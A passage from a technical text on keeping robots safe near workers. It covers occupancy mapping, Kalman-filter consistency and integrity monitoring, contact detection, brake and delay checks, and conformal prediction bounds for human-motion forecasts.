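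The robot can divide the room into small cells, mark each as free, occupied or unseen, and treat unseen cells as possibly occupied. It marks a cell as free only if a depth sensor has recently measured through it to a surface behind, not just because the person detector reports nobody. If the detector misses a kneeling worker in plain view, the cells the worker fills are still marked occupied, and the robot can keep its distance from any object it can't identify.

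The robot assumes that someone could step out of any unseen cell at walking speed. This protects people it has never detected, but it takes up a lot of space. With the earlier figures, even a robot that barely moves must stay at least 0.65 metres from a shelf that might hide somebody. The builder can recover some of that space by moving the shelf or adding a camera behind it. Depth sensors can also fail on glass and very dark surfaces, in which case the map may be wrong about which space is free.

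**Adding a different kind of sensor.** A second camera running the same network is likely to miss the same kneeling worker that the first one misses. A laser scanner, a radar or a pressure mat fails for different reasons. Suppose a camera system and a scanner each miss a worker 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss the worker 0.01% of the time. If the scanner fails one fifth of the times the camera does, both miss the worker 0.2% of the time, a rate 20 times as high. The builder has to measure how often they fail together, because the separate error rates don't show it.

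The sensors also have to cover the same danger. A scanner at ankle height can detect a worker's legs but not a hand reaching over the bench. When the scanner reports legs and the camera reports nobody, the robot should assume that a person is present and that their hands could be anywhere within arm's reach, even though this means it will sometimes stop for a trolley.

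## Testing the robot's estimate of its own position and condition

A robot uses its own estimated position to calculate its distance from a worker, so an error in that estimate can make the distance wrong even if the robot tracks the worker perfectly. Many mobile robots compute their position with a Kalman filter or a related method, which also gives the likely size of the error. The robot can check this figure while it runs, but the usual check misses some dangerous faults.

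### How a Kalman filter predicts, measures and corrects

Suppose a robot drives in a straight line. Its estimated position is 2.00 metres from its dock, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The wheels then register 50 centimetres of forward movement, so the filter predicts a position of 2.50 metres. The engineer has given the wheel movement a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The variances of independent errors add, so the prediction has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 square centimetres, or a standard deviation of 5 centimetres.

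A laser now measures the position as 2.56 metres, also with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The 6-centimetre difference between measurement and prediction is the innovation, ν. Its expected variance, S, is the sum of the two variances, 50 square centimetres.

The filter corrects the estimate by moving it part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction, called the gain, is the prediction's variance divided by S, here 25/50 = 0.5. The estimate moves 3 centimetres to 2.53 metres, and its variance shrinks to (1 − 0.5) × 25 = 12.5, a standard deviation of 3.5 centimetres. With several coordinates, the steps are the same, but covariance matrices replace the variances.

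The innovation doesn't appear in the formula for the new variance. If the laser had measured 3.10 metres, the estimate would have jumped by 30 centimetres and the filter would still have reported an uncertainty of 3.5. It calculates its uncertainty from the noise values the engineer entered, not from how well the measurements fit.

Wrong noise values can therefore make the covariance far too small. Suppose the wheel error is 4 centimetres per step, but the engineer entered 1. After many steps, the filter reports a standard deviation of 2.1 centimetres, while the actual one is 5.9. The error exceeds three reported standard deviations 28% of the time instead of 0.3%. The correct setting would also reduce the actual standard deviation to 3.7 centimetres. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes two benefits of a consistent filter: a realistic account of its own error and the right balance between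 prediction and measurement.

A wrong motion model has a similar effect. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) describes how filters that build a map while locating the robot can also lower their estimated uncertainty about quantities that the measurements don't reveal. For example, a robot mapping an unfamiliar room without a compass can't determine which way is north, but approximations in the filter may still reduce the estimated uncertainty of the robot's heading relative to north.

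### Comparing innovations with their covariance

To test the filter, the robot can compare each innovation with the size that the filter expected, using the statistic

ν′S⁻¹ν

where ν′ is ν written as a row. Suppose the robot measures its position in two dimensions, with S = diag(0.01, 0.01) square metres, which means an expected standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis. If the innovation is (0.2, 0.2) metres, the statistic is 0.04/0.01 + 0.04/0.01 = 8. For a consistent filter, it follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and stays below 5.99 in 95% of cases.

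A single value above the threshold is weak evidence of a fault, because at ten measurements a second a healthy filter exceeds 5.99 about every two seconds and reaches 8 about every five and a half. The robot therefore averages the statistic over a window, as *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes for online use. Over 50 steps, the sum has 100 degrees of freedom, and for a healthy filter the average should lie between about 1.48 and 2.59 in 95% of windows. The robot with the wrong wheel setting would average about 5.

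An average above the upper limit can mean that the covariance is too small or, as *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) notes, that the estimate is biased. An average below the lower limit means that the covariance is too large, so the robot leaves more room than it needs, which is usually safe.

Averaging over a window delays the alarm. If the innovations suddenly double in size, the average typically crosses the upper limit within half a second. If they grow by a quarter, it takes about two and a half seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2.5 metres.

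Many filters discard measurements with large innovations to guard against outliers, and this distorts the test. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual limits don't apply to the remaining measurements. If a two-dimensional filter discards every measurement whose normalized squared innovation is above 5.99, the average for a healthy filter falls from 2 to about 1.7. If the innovations are twice as large as expected, the average should be 8, but after discarding it is only 2.6, right at the limit. The filter would then discard 47% of its measurements instead of 5%, so the robot should also count how many it discards.

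### Faults that the filter follows

The test can miss a slow fault. Suppose the robot locates itself by a stack of crates on a trolley that rolls away at 1 centimetre per second. Each new measurement shifts by only a millimetre, and the filter adjusts its estimate to match. With the correct settings from the example above, the innovation averages about 2 millimetres, compared with a normal scatter of 7 centimetres. After 30 seconds, the position estimate is wrong by 30 centimetres and the test statistic has hardly changed.

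*Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety* (Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2019) models a fault as a shift in the measurements, which shifts the estimate but leaves its covariance unchanged. The drone estimator's innovations were small because it adjusted its sensor biases to absorb the disturbance. An error in a direction that the measurements don't reveal, such as north in the unfamiliar room, produces no innovation.

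Engineers can find such errors in a laboratory, where a motion-capture system provides the robot's true position. They apply the same formula to the actual error and its reported covariance. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates this test from the innovation test because a robot at work has no access to its true position.

Comparing two estimates helps detect a fault only if they don't share it. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) compares two position solutions for a vehicle, but both use the same satellite signals. The system therefore raises a warning when the solutions disagree but doesn't use their agreement to bound the error.

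### Integrity monitoring

A robot may have to stop even when its covariance is accurate, because the error the covariance describes could be too large for the task. Satellite navigation for aircraft handles this with integrity monitoring. The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate, and the integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without an effective warning in the allowed time. Yan and colleagues emphasise that a small average error does not show that this risk is low enough.

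A builder can set the alert limit from the protective separation distance. If that distance includes 20 centimetres for the robot's own position error, the alert limit is 20 centimetres, because a larger error would reduce the clearance assumed in the calculation.

The most dangerous fault is a medium-sized one. Suppose the position error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and a fault detector raises an alarm when its reading exceeds 3. The noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the reading rises by 1 for every 5 centimetres of error the fault causes.

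| Shift caused by the fault | Error exceeds 20 cm | No alarm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.1% | 98% | 0.1% |
| 10 cm | 2.3% | 84% | 1.9% |
| 17.5 cm | 31% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 25 cm | 84% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 30 cm | 98% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows in advance how large a fault will be, so Duenas Arana and colleagues assume the worst one. They multiply the probability that this fault causes an undetected error by the probability that the fault is present, then add the risk from ordinary noise. If a fault is present in one case in 1,000, the integrity risk in the example is 0.001 × 0.095 + 0.00006, or about one in 6,300.

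The protection level comes from the same calculation in reverse. It starts with the allowed risk and finds the bound that the position error will exceed without an alarm no more often than that. For a risk of one in 100,000, the protection level would be about 28 centimetres, nearly twice the 15 centimetres that three standard deviations would give. This is above the alert limit of 20 centimetres, so the robot can't rely on its position for this task. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for locating vehicles in tunnels, uses this comparison to choose between three operating states. The system is nominal while the protection level is within the alert limit and all checks pass, degraded if the protection level is above the limit, and in fallback if the bound is invalid.

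These risks apply to a single moment, while machine safety standards limit dangerous failures per hour. Multiplying them by the number of checks per hour would overstate the hourly risk if one fault lasts for many checks, and Yan and colleagues point out that the conversion must account for dependence over time. Even so, one in 6,300 per check is far higher than one in a million per hour.

Duenas Arana and colleagues calculated the risk that a robot locating itself by mapped landmarks would have an undetected position error above an alert limit of 1 metre. In simulation, the risk peaked where the robot passed from widely spaced landmarks to closely spaced ones, because the arrangement of landmarks there made its sideways position hard to determine. On recorded data with tree trunks as landmarks, cutting the laser's range from 25 to 20 metres increased the risk considerably. They did not count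 how many undetected errors actually occurred. They also assumed that landmark faults are independent, but one parked lorry could hide several trunks at once.

*Reliable GNSS Localization Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) addresses simultaneous faults in city streets, where buildings reflect several satellite signals. The computation needed to check all combinations of measurements grows quickly, since 20 measurements contain 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The paper's filter instead gives each measurement a weight and reduces it when the measurement disagrees with the likely positions, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of measurements.

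Laconte, Lisus and Barfoot (2023) object in *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* that detecting faults is different from locating the robot well. A place with a very poor map can count as safe if a robot there can easily tell that it is lost. They calculate the largest position error that can come from faults too small for the outlier filter to remove. Suppose a robot averages ten laser distances to a wall and discards any that are off by more than 50 centimetres. If a trolley shortens three of them by just under that amount, the position is wrong by almost 15 centimetres. If the robot averaged only four distances, the same three faults would make it wrong by almost 38 centimetres.

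### How well the bounds held on real robots

*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) tested protection levels on five recordings from a small drone in a machine hall. The drone located itself by matching visual features to a map, and a laser tracker provided its true position. The protection level was the largest error that one undetected false match could cause, plus three standard deviations of noise.

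With the software's default noise setting, the error along each axis should have stayed within three standard deviations in 99.7% of frames. Along one axis, it did so in only 22% to 54%, depending on the recording. The error stayed within the protection level in about 85% of frames in the worst recording and about 95% in the others. Raising the assumed noise increased these figures to about 95% and nearly 100%. Errors in the map, which the calculation does not account for, caused some of the remaining failures. The wider bound can also cause more false warnings.

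*Beyond Dead Reckoning* uses "protection level", a term from aviation, only for error bounds backed by evidence of how often they contain the true error, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it warns. A bound that fails in 5% of frames is an improvement, but it isn't yet a protection level in this sense.

*Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that uses fixed error limits instead of probabilities. It assumes that every sensor error stays within its limit and calculates all the positions compatible with those limits. On ten recordings from a wheeled robot, the calculated regions always contained the true position. FAST-LIO2, a widely used laser-and-inertial estimator, produced regions that should have contained the true position 99.73% of the time but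 did so 0.05% of the time on average. For PALoc, a method designed to estimate its own uncertainty, the figure was between 13% and 74%, depending on the noise setting.

Zhu and colleagues blame the Gaussian distribution rather than the noise settings for the poor results of the older methods. Their own indoor test contradicts this, because PALoc reached 100% coverage there once they increased its assumed noise. Besides the sensor limits, their guarantee depends on how the method handles directions that the laser can barely measure, such as the robot's position along a long corridor. When the researchers switched off that part of the method, coverage in the corridor fell from 100% to zero.

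The drawback is that the bound is wide. Indoors, the regions averaged about 1.8 metres across, or 90 centimetres to each side, although the typical error was 23 to 35 centimetres. A robot could use this bound to keep away from a staircase, but it is too wide for reaching past a worker's wrist.

### Camera, joints and payload

When a robot works close to a person, errors within the arm and between the arm and the camera become important. The robot converts a hand position from the camera's coordinates to its own, using a stored estimate of where the camera is mounted. If someone knocks the camera out of place, that estimate is wrong. The filter that estimates the robot's position may never use this camera, in which case the misalignment won't show up in its innovations.

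To check the alignment of its camera and arm, the robot can calculate its gripper's position from the joint angles and compare it with the position of a gripper marker in the camera image. If the two differ by 3 centimetres, the error could be in either the camera or the arm. Markers fixed to the bench help to tell which, because moving the camera also shifts them in the image and a joint error doesn't. One small marker isn't enough, because it stays in the same place in the image if the camera rotates about the line of sight to it.

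An angle error at the shoulder displaces the gripper in the same way as a heading error of the base. A heavy part also bends the arm. If the shoulder joint twists by one radian per 10,000 newton metres and the gripper holds 5 kilograms at 80 centimetres from the shoulder, the load of 39 newton metres lowers the gripper by about 3 millimetres. A sensor on the motor side of the gears doesn't detect this twist.

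Svarny and colleagues used the robot's repeatability of 0.1 millimetres as its position uncertainty, which can be too optimistic because of these errors. Repeatability measures how closely an arm returns to the same place, so an arm with a shoulder offset can have good repeatability and still be in the wrong place.

### Detecting contact from joint torques

An arm can detect a touch by comparing the torque it measures at each joint with the torque that its own motion should require:

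r = τ_measured − (M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_friction)

q stands for the joint angles, and the dots mark velocity and acceleration. The terms in brackets are the torques due to the arm's acceleration, the forces that arise as its joints move together, gravity and friction. If the model is right, the residual r contains only noise until something pushes on the arm.

The arm reports a contact when r exceeds a threshold. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 newton metres, the arm takes 1,000 independent readings a second, and a person touches it 60 centimetres from the joint.

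| Threshold | Average time between false stops | Push needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 N m | 16 seconds | 10 N |
| 7.5 N m | 29 minutes | 12.5 N |
| 9 N m | 141 hours | 15 N |

In this ideal case, a slightly higher threshold removes nearly all false stops with little loss of sensitivity. Real residuals also contain model errors, which don't average out. If the arm holds a part half a kilogram heavier than the model assumes, 60 centimetres from the joint, the residual has a constant offset of 2.9 newton metres. With the middle threshold, the arm would then stop falsely about once a second. A push in the direction opposite to the offset would have to reach 17 newtons instead of 12.5 for the arm to detect it.

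Raising the threshold enough to prevent the false stops would hide the payload error and make the arm less sensitive to people. The builder should have the arm weigh each part after picking it up, while nobody is touching it, and use that weight to correct the model.

Torque sensing at a joint also can't detect a force whose line passes through that joint's axis, because the force produces no torque there. The arm has to detect it at another joint. The residual changes only after contact, so this check can limit the force of a collision but can't prevent the collision.

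### Brakes and delays

Worn brakes and longer delays both increase the required separation distance, so the robot has to measure them as well. It can drive at a known speed v in an empty area, brake fully and record the braking distance d. The deceleration is v²/(2d). At 1 metre per second, a braking distance of 25 centimetres means a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and 30 centimetres means 1.7. Ordinary stops provide more data but are usually gentle, so they don't show how hard the robot can brake. A test with an empty gripper or tray doesn't show how well it brakes with a full load.

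The robot can measure its delay by recording when a camera captures an image and when the motors respond to it. Rare long delays may barely change the average. If 99 images take 60 milliseconds each and one takes 500, the average is about 64 milliseconds, but at 25 images a second the long delay occurs every four seconds.

A delay that the filter doesn't model also shows up in the innovations. At 1 metre per second, a position measurement that is 60 milliseconds old lags 6 centimetres behind the robot. This offset changes direction when the robot drives backwards and disappears when it stops, which helps to distinguish a delay from a misplaced sensor.

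*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) proposes scoring each capability by its error variance and response rate. The reliability score is the allowed variance divided by the actual variance, or zero if the actual variance exceeds the limit. With an allowed standard deviation of 3 centimetres, an actual standard deviation of 2 centimetres scores 2.25, and one of 3.1 centimetres scores zero. The framework uses variance because the true error is normally unknown during operation. If the robot takes that variance from a filter that underestimates it, the score will be too high.

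### Reassessing the task when predictions fail

Measuring the robot's condition doesn't show whether it can still finish its task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a method for estimating this. Before starting the task, the robot simulates it many times and calculates its confidence that the result will be better than a chosen target. It also stores the predicted distribution of its state at each time step. During the task, it compares its observations with these predictions and repeats the simulations only if they don't match.

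The comparison uses a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. An index of 1 means no surprise, and an index near 0 means a large surprise. For the innovation of (0.2, 0.2) metres in the earlier example, the index would be 0.018. Conlon and colleagues trigger a new assessment when the index for any monitored quantity falls below 0.05.

In tests of the method, a simulated robot tried to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could damage the robot, and dust disturbed its movement. In half the tests, the obstacles changed after ten steps without the robot's knowledge. The robot chose its goal at random, by a single assessment at the start, or by assessments repeated after surprises. It made 100 delivery attempts under each condition.

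When the obstacles stayed in place, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved, repeated assessment led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative (p ≤ 0.0001). In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. Accurate updates matter because people act on them. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), operators gave the robot more control when it reported higher confidence.

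The experiments used only simulation, under conditions that favoured the method. The robot's internal model matched the motion of the simulated world exactly and lacked only the unknown obstacles. The trigger is also sensitive enough that, with two independent quantities and a threshold of 0.05, a correct model could still trigger a reassessment in about one step in ten. In the simulation these reassessments took only computing time, but a robot that paused for each one would get little done.

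*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) proposes a different trigger, based on whether new observations still improve what the system has learned. This trigger outperformed classical surprise measures in synthetic tests and in pollution mapping, but neither involved a robot's physical condition.

A robot with worn brakes may notice that it stopped 17 centimetres past the point it predicted and start a new assessment. Before that assessment, it has to replace the braking value in its simulation with the one it has just measured. Otherwise, it will predict the same short stops as before and regain its old confidence.

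## Turning uncertainty scores into error bounds that hold

A planner needs a minimum distance, in centimetres, to keep between the gripper and a worker's wrist. The checks described so far mostly produce other quantities, such as a variance, a distance from the training data or a value of β. Even a score that rises reliably with the error doesn't show how large the error could be or how often it will exceed a given size. To get a bound, the builder has to compare the scores with errors measured on recorded cases.

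### Ranking errors and predicting how often they occur

A good uncertainty score ranks bad estimates above good ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A score can also be accurate as a probability, and the expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from that. To calculate ECE, the builder groups cases with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

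A score can have either property without the other. Suppose a tracker makes 100 estimates of a wrist's position, and 20 of them are off by more than 5 centimetres. Three monitors each output a probability of such an error.

| Monitor | Stated probability of a large error | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for the 20 bad estimates, 60% for the 80 good ones | 1.00 | 50% |
| B | 20% for all 100 estimates | 0.50 | 0% |
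| C | 80% for 20 estimates, 16 of them bad; 5% for the other 80, 4 of them bad | 0.88 | 0% |

Monitor A separates the bad estimates from the good ones perfectly, but its probabilities are all above 50%, so a robot that stopped at that threshold would never move. Monitor B has the right overall rate, but its probabilities don't distinguish bad estimates from good ones. Monitor C ranks estimates less well than A, but the robot can use its probabilities without adjustment.

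The builder can correct monitor A with recorded data, which would show that a stated 60% means 0% and a stated 90% means 100%. No such conversion helps monitor B. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich measured both properties on a Sawyer robot arm that arranged blocks on a table and predicted whether it would succeed. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.774 and an ECE of 24.4%. Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to actual outcomes, cut the ECE to 1.8%. The AUC stayed at 0.774 because a rising curve changes the probabilities but not their order. The recordings covered only normal operation and a camera failure, so the 1.8% may not hold for other faults.

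A better ranking requires more information. Cao and colleagues trained another model on four inputs, including the distance from the training data and the share of the task already done. It reached an AUC of 0.948 and an ECE of 2.6%. But it predicted whether the original prediction was correct, not whether the arm would succeed, so the two AUC values aren't directly comparable.

### Conformal prediction step by step

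A calibrated probability of failure is still not a distance. Split conformal prediction produces one in four steps:

1. Set aside n recorded cases that played no part in training the predictor.
2. For each case, calculate a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual wrist position.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉ and ε is the acceptable miss rate. The brackets mean rounding up.
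4. Use that score as the radius of a sphere around each new prediction.

With 999 cases and ε = 0.05, k = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 11 centimetres, the robot draws a sphere with a radius of 11 centimetres around every wrist position it predicts.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the radius. This reasoning holds for any error distribution and any predictor, though a poor predictor produces a large sphere.

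A fixed radius wastes space when the wrist is visible and may be too small when a carton hides it. The builder can instead divide each error by the standard deviation the network predicted for it, as Thumm and colleagues did for human joints. If the k-th smallest ratio is 3, the radius is three times the predicted standard deviation, so a visible wrist with a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres gets a radius of 4.5 centimetres, and a hidden one with 6 centimetres gets 18. The calibration sets the overall miss rate, but the spheres will be larger where the errors are larger only if the predicted standard deviations track the actual errors.

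The guarantee applies only to the quantity that the score measures. Thumm and colleagues cite a method by Ma and colleagues that calibrated forecasts of human motion in a network's internal coordinates. The method aimed for 95% coverage, but coverage was only 79.3% when measured as positions in space.

### How many cases a small miss rate needs

If k is larger than n, the calibration data contain no score large enough, and the rule returns an infinite radius. For ε = 0.05, 19 cases are enough to avoid this. For ε = 0.0001, the builder needs at least 9,999 cases. With exactly 9,999, the radius is the largest error in the data, so a single mislabelled frame can determine it.

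The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected, as Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*. The robot has only one such set, which may give too small a radius. With 999 cases and a target of 5%, about one calibration set in 100 gives a radius that the error exceeds more than 6.7% of the time.

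*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a stricter guarantee that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the particular calibration set used. To be 99% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the builder would take the 965th smallest of the 999 errors instead of the 950th. The difference between the two guarantees matters more at small miss rates. A radius based on 9,999 cases has a 37% chance of missing more often than once in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 cases.

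Recalculating the radius as new data arrive gives more chances of an unlucky result. Hultberg and colleagues extend the guarantee so that it holds with high probability at every point as the calibration set grows.

Frames from one recording are not separate cases. At 25 frames a second, a camera records 9,999 frames in less than seven minutes, possibly all of one worker tightening the same bolt. Because their forecasts overlapped heavily, Thumm and colleagues counted them as fewer cases when calculating the confidence in their results. Collecting 9,999 cases would take about 11 hours of continuous movement if each case had to be a new four-second movement.

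### What a 95% average leaves out

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded cases and the new one is equally probable. If the builder recorded 20 workers on the day shift and the robot then meets a new worker at night, the order matters, and its guarantee no longer applies.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all cases, including easy ones. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 forecasts, 950 while the worker is across the room and 50 while the worker reaches past the gripper. The error bounds could hold for all 950 of the first group, fail for all 50 of the second, and still meet the 95% target.

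| Situation | Forecasts | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker across the room | 950 | 19 | 98% |
| Worker reaching past the gripper | 50 | 31 | 38% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The sets fulfil their guarantee and fail in most of the close encounters, which are the ones that can hurt someone.

The builder can calibrate the close encounters separately, which gives them a larger radius and their own 95% guarantee. But that group must then contain the minimum number of cases by itself. If one forecast in 20 is a close encounter, a 99.99% guarantee for that group takes about 200,000 forecasts in total. The builder also has to define the groups by something the robot knows when it makes the forecast, such as the measured distance to the wrist, and not by whether the wrist is about to move unexpectedly. No finite number of groups produces a guarantee for each worker in each posture.

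### Treating a whole movement as one case

A forecast usually covers several moments, and the robot needs the error bounds to hold at all of them. If each of ten moments has 95% coverage, from 5% to 50% of forecasts can contain at least one miss, depending on how much the misses coincide. In Thumm and colleagues' work, a miss rate of 0.016% per joint and moment corresponded to 1.3% per complete forecast.

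Lindemann and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by calibrating each moment separately at a stricter miss rate, ε divided by the number of moments. With ten moments and a target of 5%, each moment may miss 0.5% of the time, so at most 5% of movements can contain a miss. Later methods give each movement a single score instead. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the largest error at any moment of the movement:

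s = max_t ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖

Here ŷ_t is the predicted position at time t and y_t is the actual one. The rule for k then works as before, and with probability 1 − ε the person stays within the radius for the entire movement. Errors at neighbouring moments can depend on each other to any degree, because only complete movements have to be exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same idea to robot teams. It combines the errors of all robots of one type in a mission into one score, which can allow, for example, one of five robots to exceed its bound.

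Using only the largest error from each prediction makes the radius larger and leaves fewer cases from which to calculate it. Prediction errors grow with time, so the largest one usually comes at the end. If errors reach 40 centimetres after a second, the robot may have to keep more than 40 centimetres away from the position predicted for a tenth of a second ahead, even though 6 centimetres would be enough. Dividing each error by the typical error for that moment before taking the maximum removes most of this unnecessary distance, provided that the typical errors come from separate data. Binny and Dixit calculate a separate radius for each look-ahead time, which keeps the early ones small, but their guarantee then covers each look-ahead time separately, not all of them together.

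Lindemann and colleagues also assumed that the robot's actions don't influence the person.

### Correcting the radius after each miss

If people's behaviour changes over time, the robot can adjust the radius as it works. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this by continuously re-estimating a single parameter, as *Performative Risk Control* (2025) summarises it. That parameter is the miss rate ε_t with which the robot calculates its next radius:

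ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − m_t)

Here m_t is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 if it didn't, ε is the target miss rate, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers ε_t by 0.0095, which enlarges the next radius. Each success raises ε_t by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

This method does not require exchangeability. Whatever people do, the observed miss rate after T forecasts lies within about 1/(γT) of the target. With γ = 0.01, that margin is one percentage point after 10,000 forecasts. Dixit and colleagues applied the method to motion planning in 2023. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that it needs a long warm-up with real people before its guarantee is of much use. For a target miss rate of one in 10,000, the margin is as large as the target even after a million forecasts.

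A more basic problem is that the method widens the radius only after a miss. If every prediction succeeds, ε_t keeps rising and the radius keeps shrinking until the person leaves it. In the example, 1,900 successes in a row would raise ε_t from 5% to 100% and shrink the radius to zero. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. After 900 successes in a row, ε_t would have risen to 50%, and the robot could then miss 53 times in a row before the radius became infinite. At 25 forecasts a second, that is about two seconds, long enough for someone to lean across the bench. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to a related method that limits only the average violation over time.

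A small target makes the corrections extreme. With a target of one in 10,000 and the same γ, a single miss pushes ε_t below zero, which makes the radius infinite for about 9,900 forecasts. A smaller γ prevents this but makes the robot slower to adapt.

A miss doesn't always cause an injury, because the person can leave the predicted region while the robot is still 3 metres away. The robot can learn from such misses without risk, although errors at a distance may not resemble those made up close, when a sleeve fills half the image. A builder could also let the adaptive rule enlarge the radius but never reduce it below the value from offline calibration, so that a long run without misses can't erode the robot's margin. This makes the robot somewhat less efficient.

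### Limiting the average size of the error

Conformal prediction counts a miss by 1 centimetre the same as a miss by 50. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a loss that the builder chooses, such as the number of centimetres by which the error exceeds a margin λ. The robot uses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where L_i(λ) is the loss in recorded case i, B the largest possible loss and α the permitted average. With 999 cases, B = 50 centimetres and α = 1 centimetre, the recorded losses may add up to 950 centimetres.

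An average excess of 1 centimetre could mean 1 centimetre in every case or 50 centimetres in one case out of 50. Without knowing more, the builder has to add 20 centimetres to the margin to get a bound that holds in 95% of cases, because an average of 1 centimetre allows an excess of 20 in up to 5% of them. A loss that grows faster than the error, or that counts only contact with the head, would reflect actual harm more closely.

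Gonzales and colleagues adapt the rule to dependent data, and a safety filter based on their version reduced collisions in simulation. They multiply a case's weight by a factor ρ for each step back in time, so that recent cases count more. The guarantee becomes α + β, where β measures how far the cases are from being exchangeable. They concede that β is difficult to compute but argue that it is probably small when conditions change gradually. That argument does not cover abrupt changes, such as a knocked camera or a new worker.

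The weights also limit how low a risk the robot can guarantee. With ρ = 0.99, they add up to at most 99, however long the recording is, so the robot effectively has at most 99 cases. With B = 50 centimetres, it can't guarantee an average below half a centimetre.

If the builder knows how conditions have changed, reweighting can be more precise. For example, if close encounters make up 5% of the recorded cases but 20% of the robot's new job, each recorded close encounter should count four times. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) examines this correction when the predictive model stays fixed but the robot starts to choose its actions differently, and shows that errors in the estimated weights reduce coverage. *When Environments Shift* (2026) generates synthetic data that approximate the new conditions, but its experiments still needed an extra allowance, even when the synthetic data were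 close to the real data.

### When the robot's new margin changes the person

Suppose a builder records workers beside a robot that always stays a metre away, calculates an error radius of 11 centimetres, and lets the robot use it. The robot now passes much closer, and workers lean back, hurry or pull their hands away. Using the radius has changed how the workers move, so the errors it was calculated from no longer describe them.

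Binny and Dixit measured this effect with simulated vehicles that crossed a circle 10 metres wide and reacted to each other. Only one vehicle used conformal margins in the two-vehicle test, while all of them did in the three-vehicle test.

| Calibration | Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | Two vehicles: runs with a collision | Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | Three vehicles: runs with a collision |
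|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | – | 35.2% |
| Once, with 1,000 runs | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Four rounds of 250 runs | 12.35% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Four rounds, retraining the predictor each time | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating only once made the margins far too wide with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow with three. A builder therefore can't assume that the feedback will leave the margins wide enough. Repeating the calibration under the new behaviour brought the miss rates close to or below the target, although the version without retraining still missed slightly too often with three vehicles. When that version ran for more rounds, its margins began to change again.

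The repeated method's guarantee holds only once the margin has settled. Until then, the robot works among people with a margin that may be wrong. The margin is certain to settle if any change in it alters people's movements only enough to cause a smaller change in the next margin. For example, a 10-centimetre change would have to change the next margin by less than 10 centimetres.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues try to keep every round safe. The robot starts with a radius large enough for any behaviour, collects data, and calculates the radius q that those data support. It then moves only part of the way towards q, because the smaller radius will itself change how people behave. When the radius shrinks, the rule is

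r_new = (q + κ·r_old) / (1 + κ)

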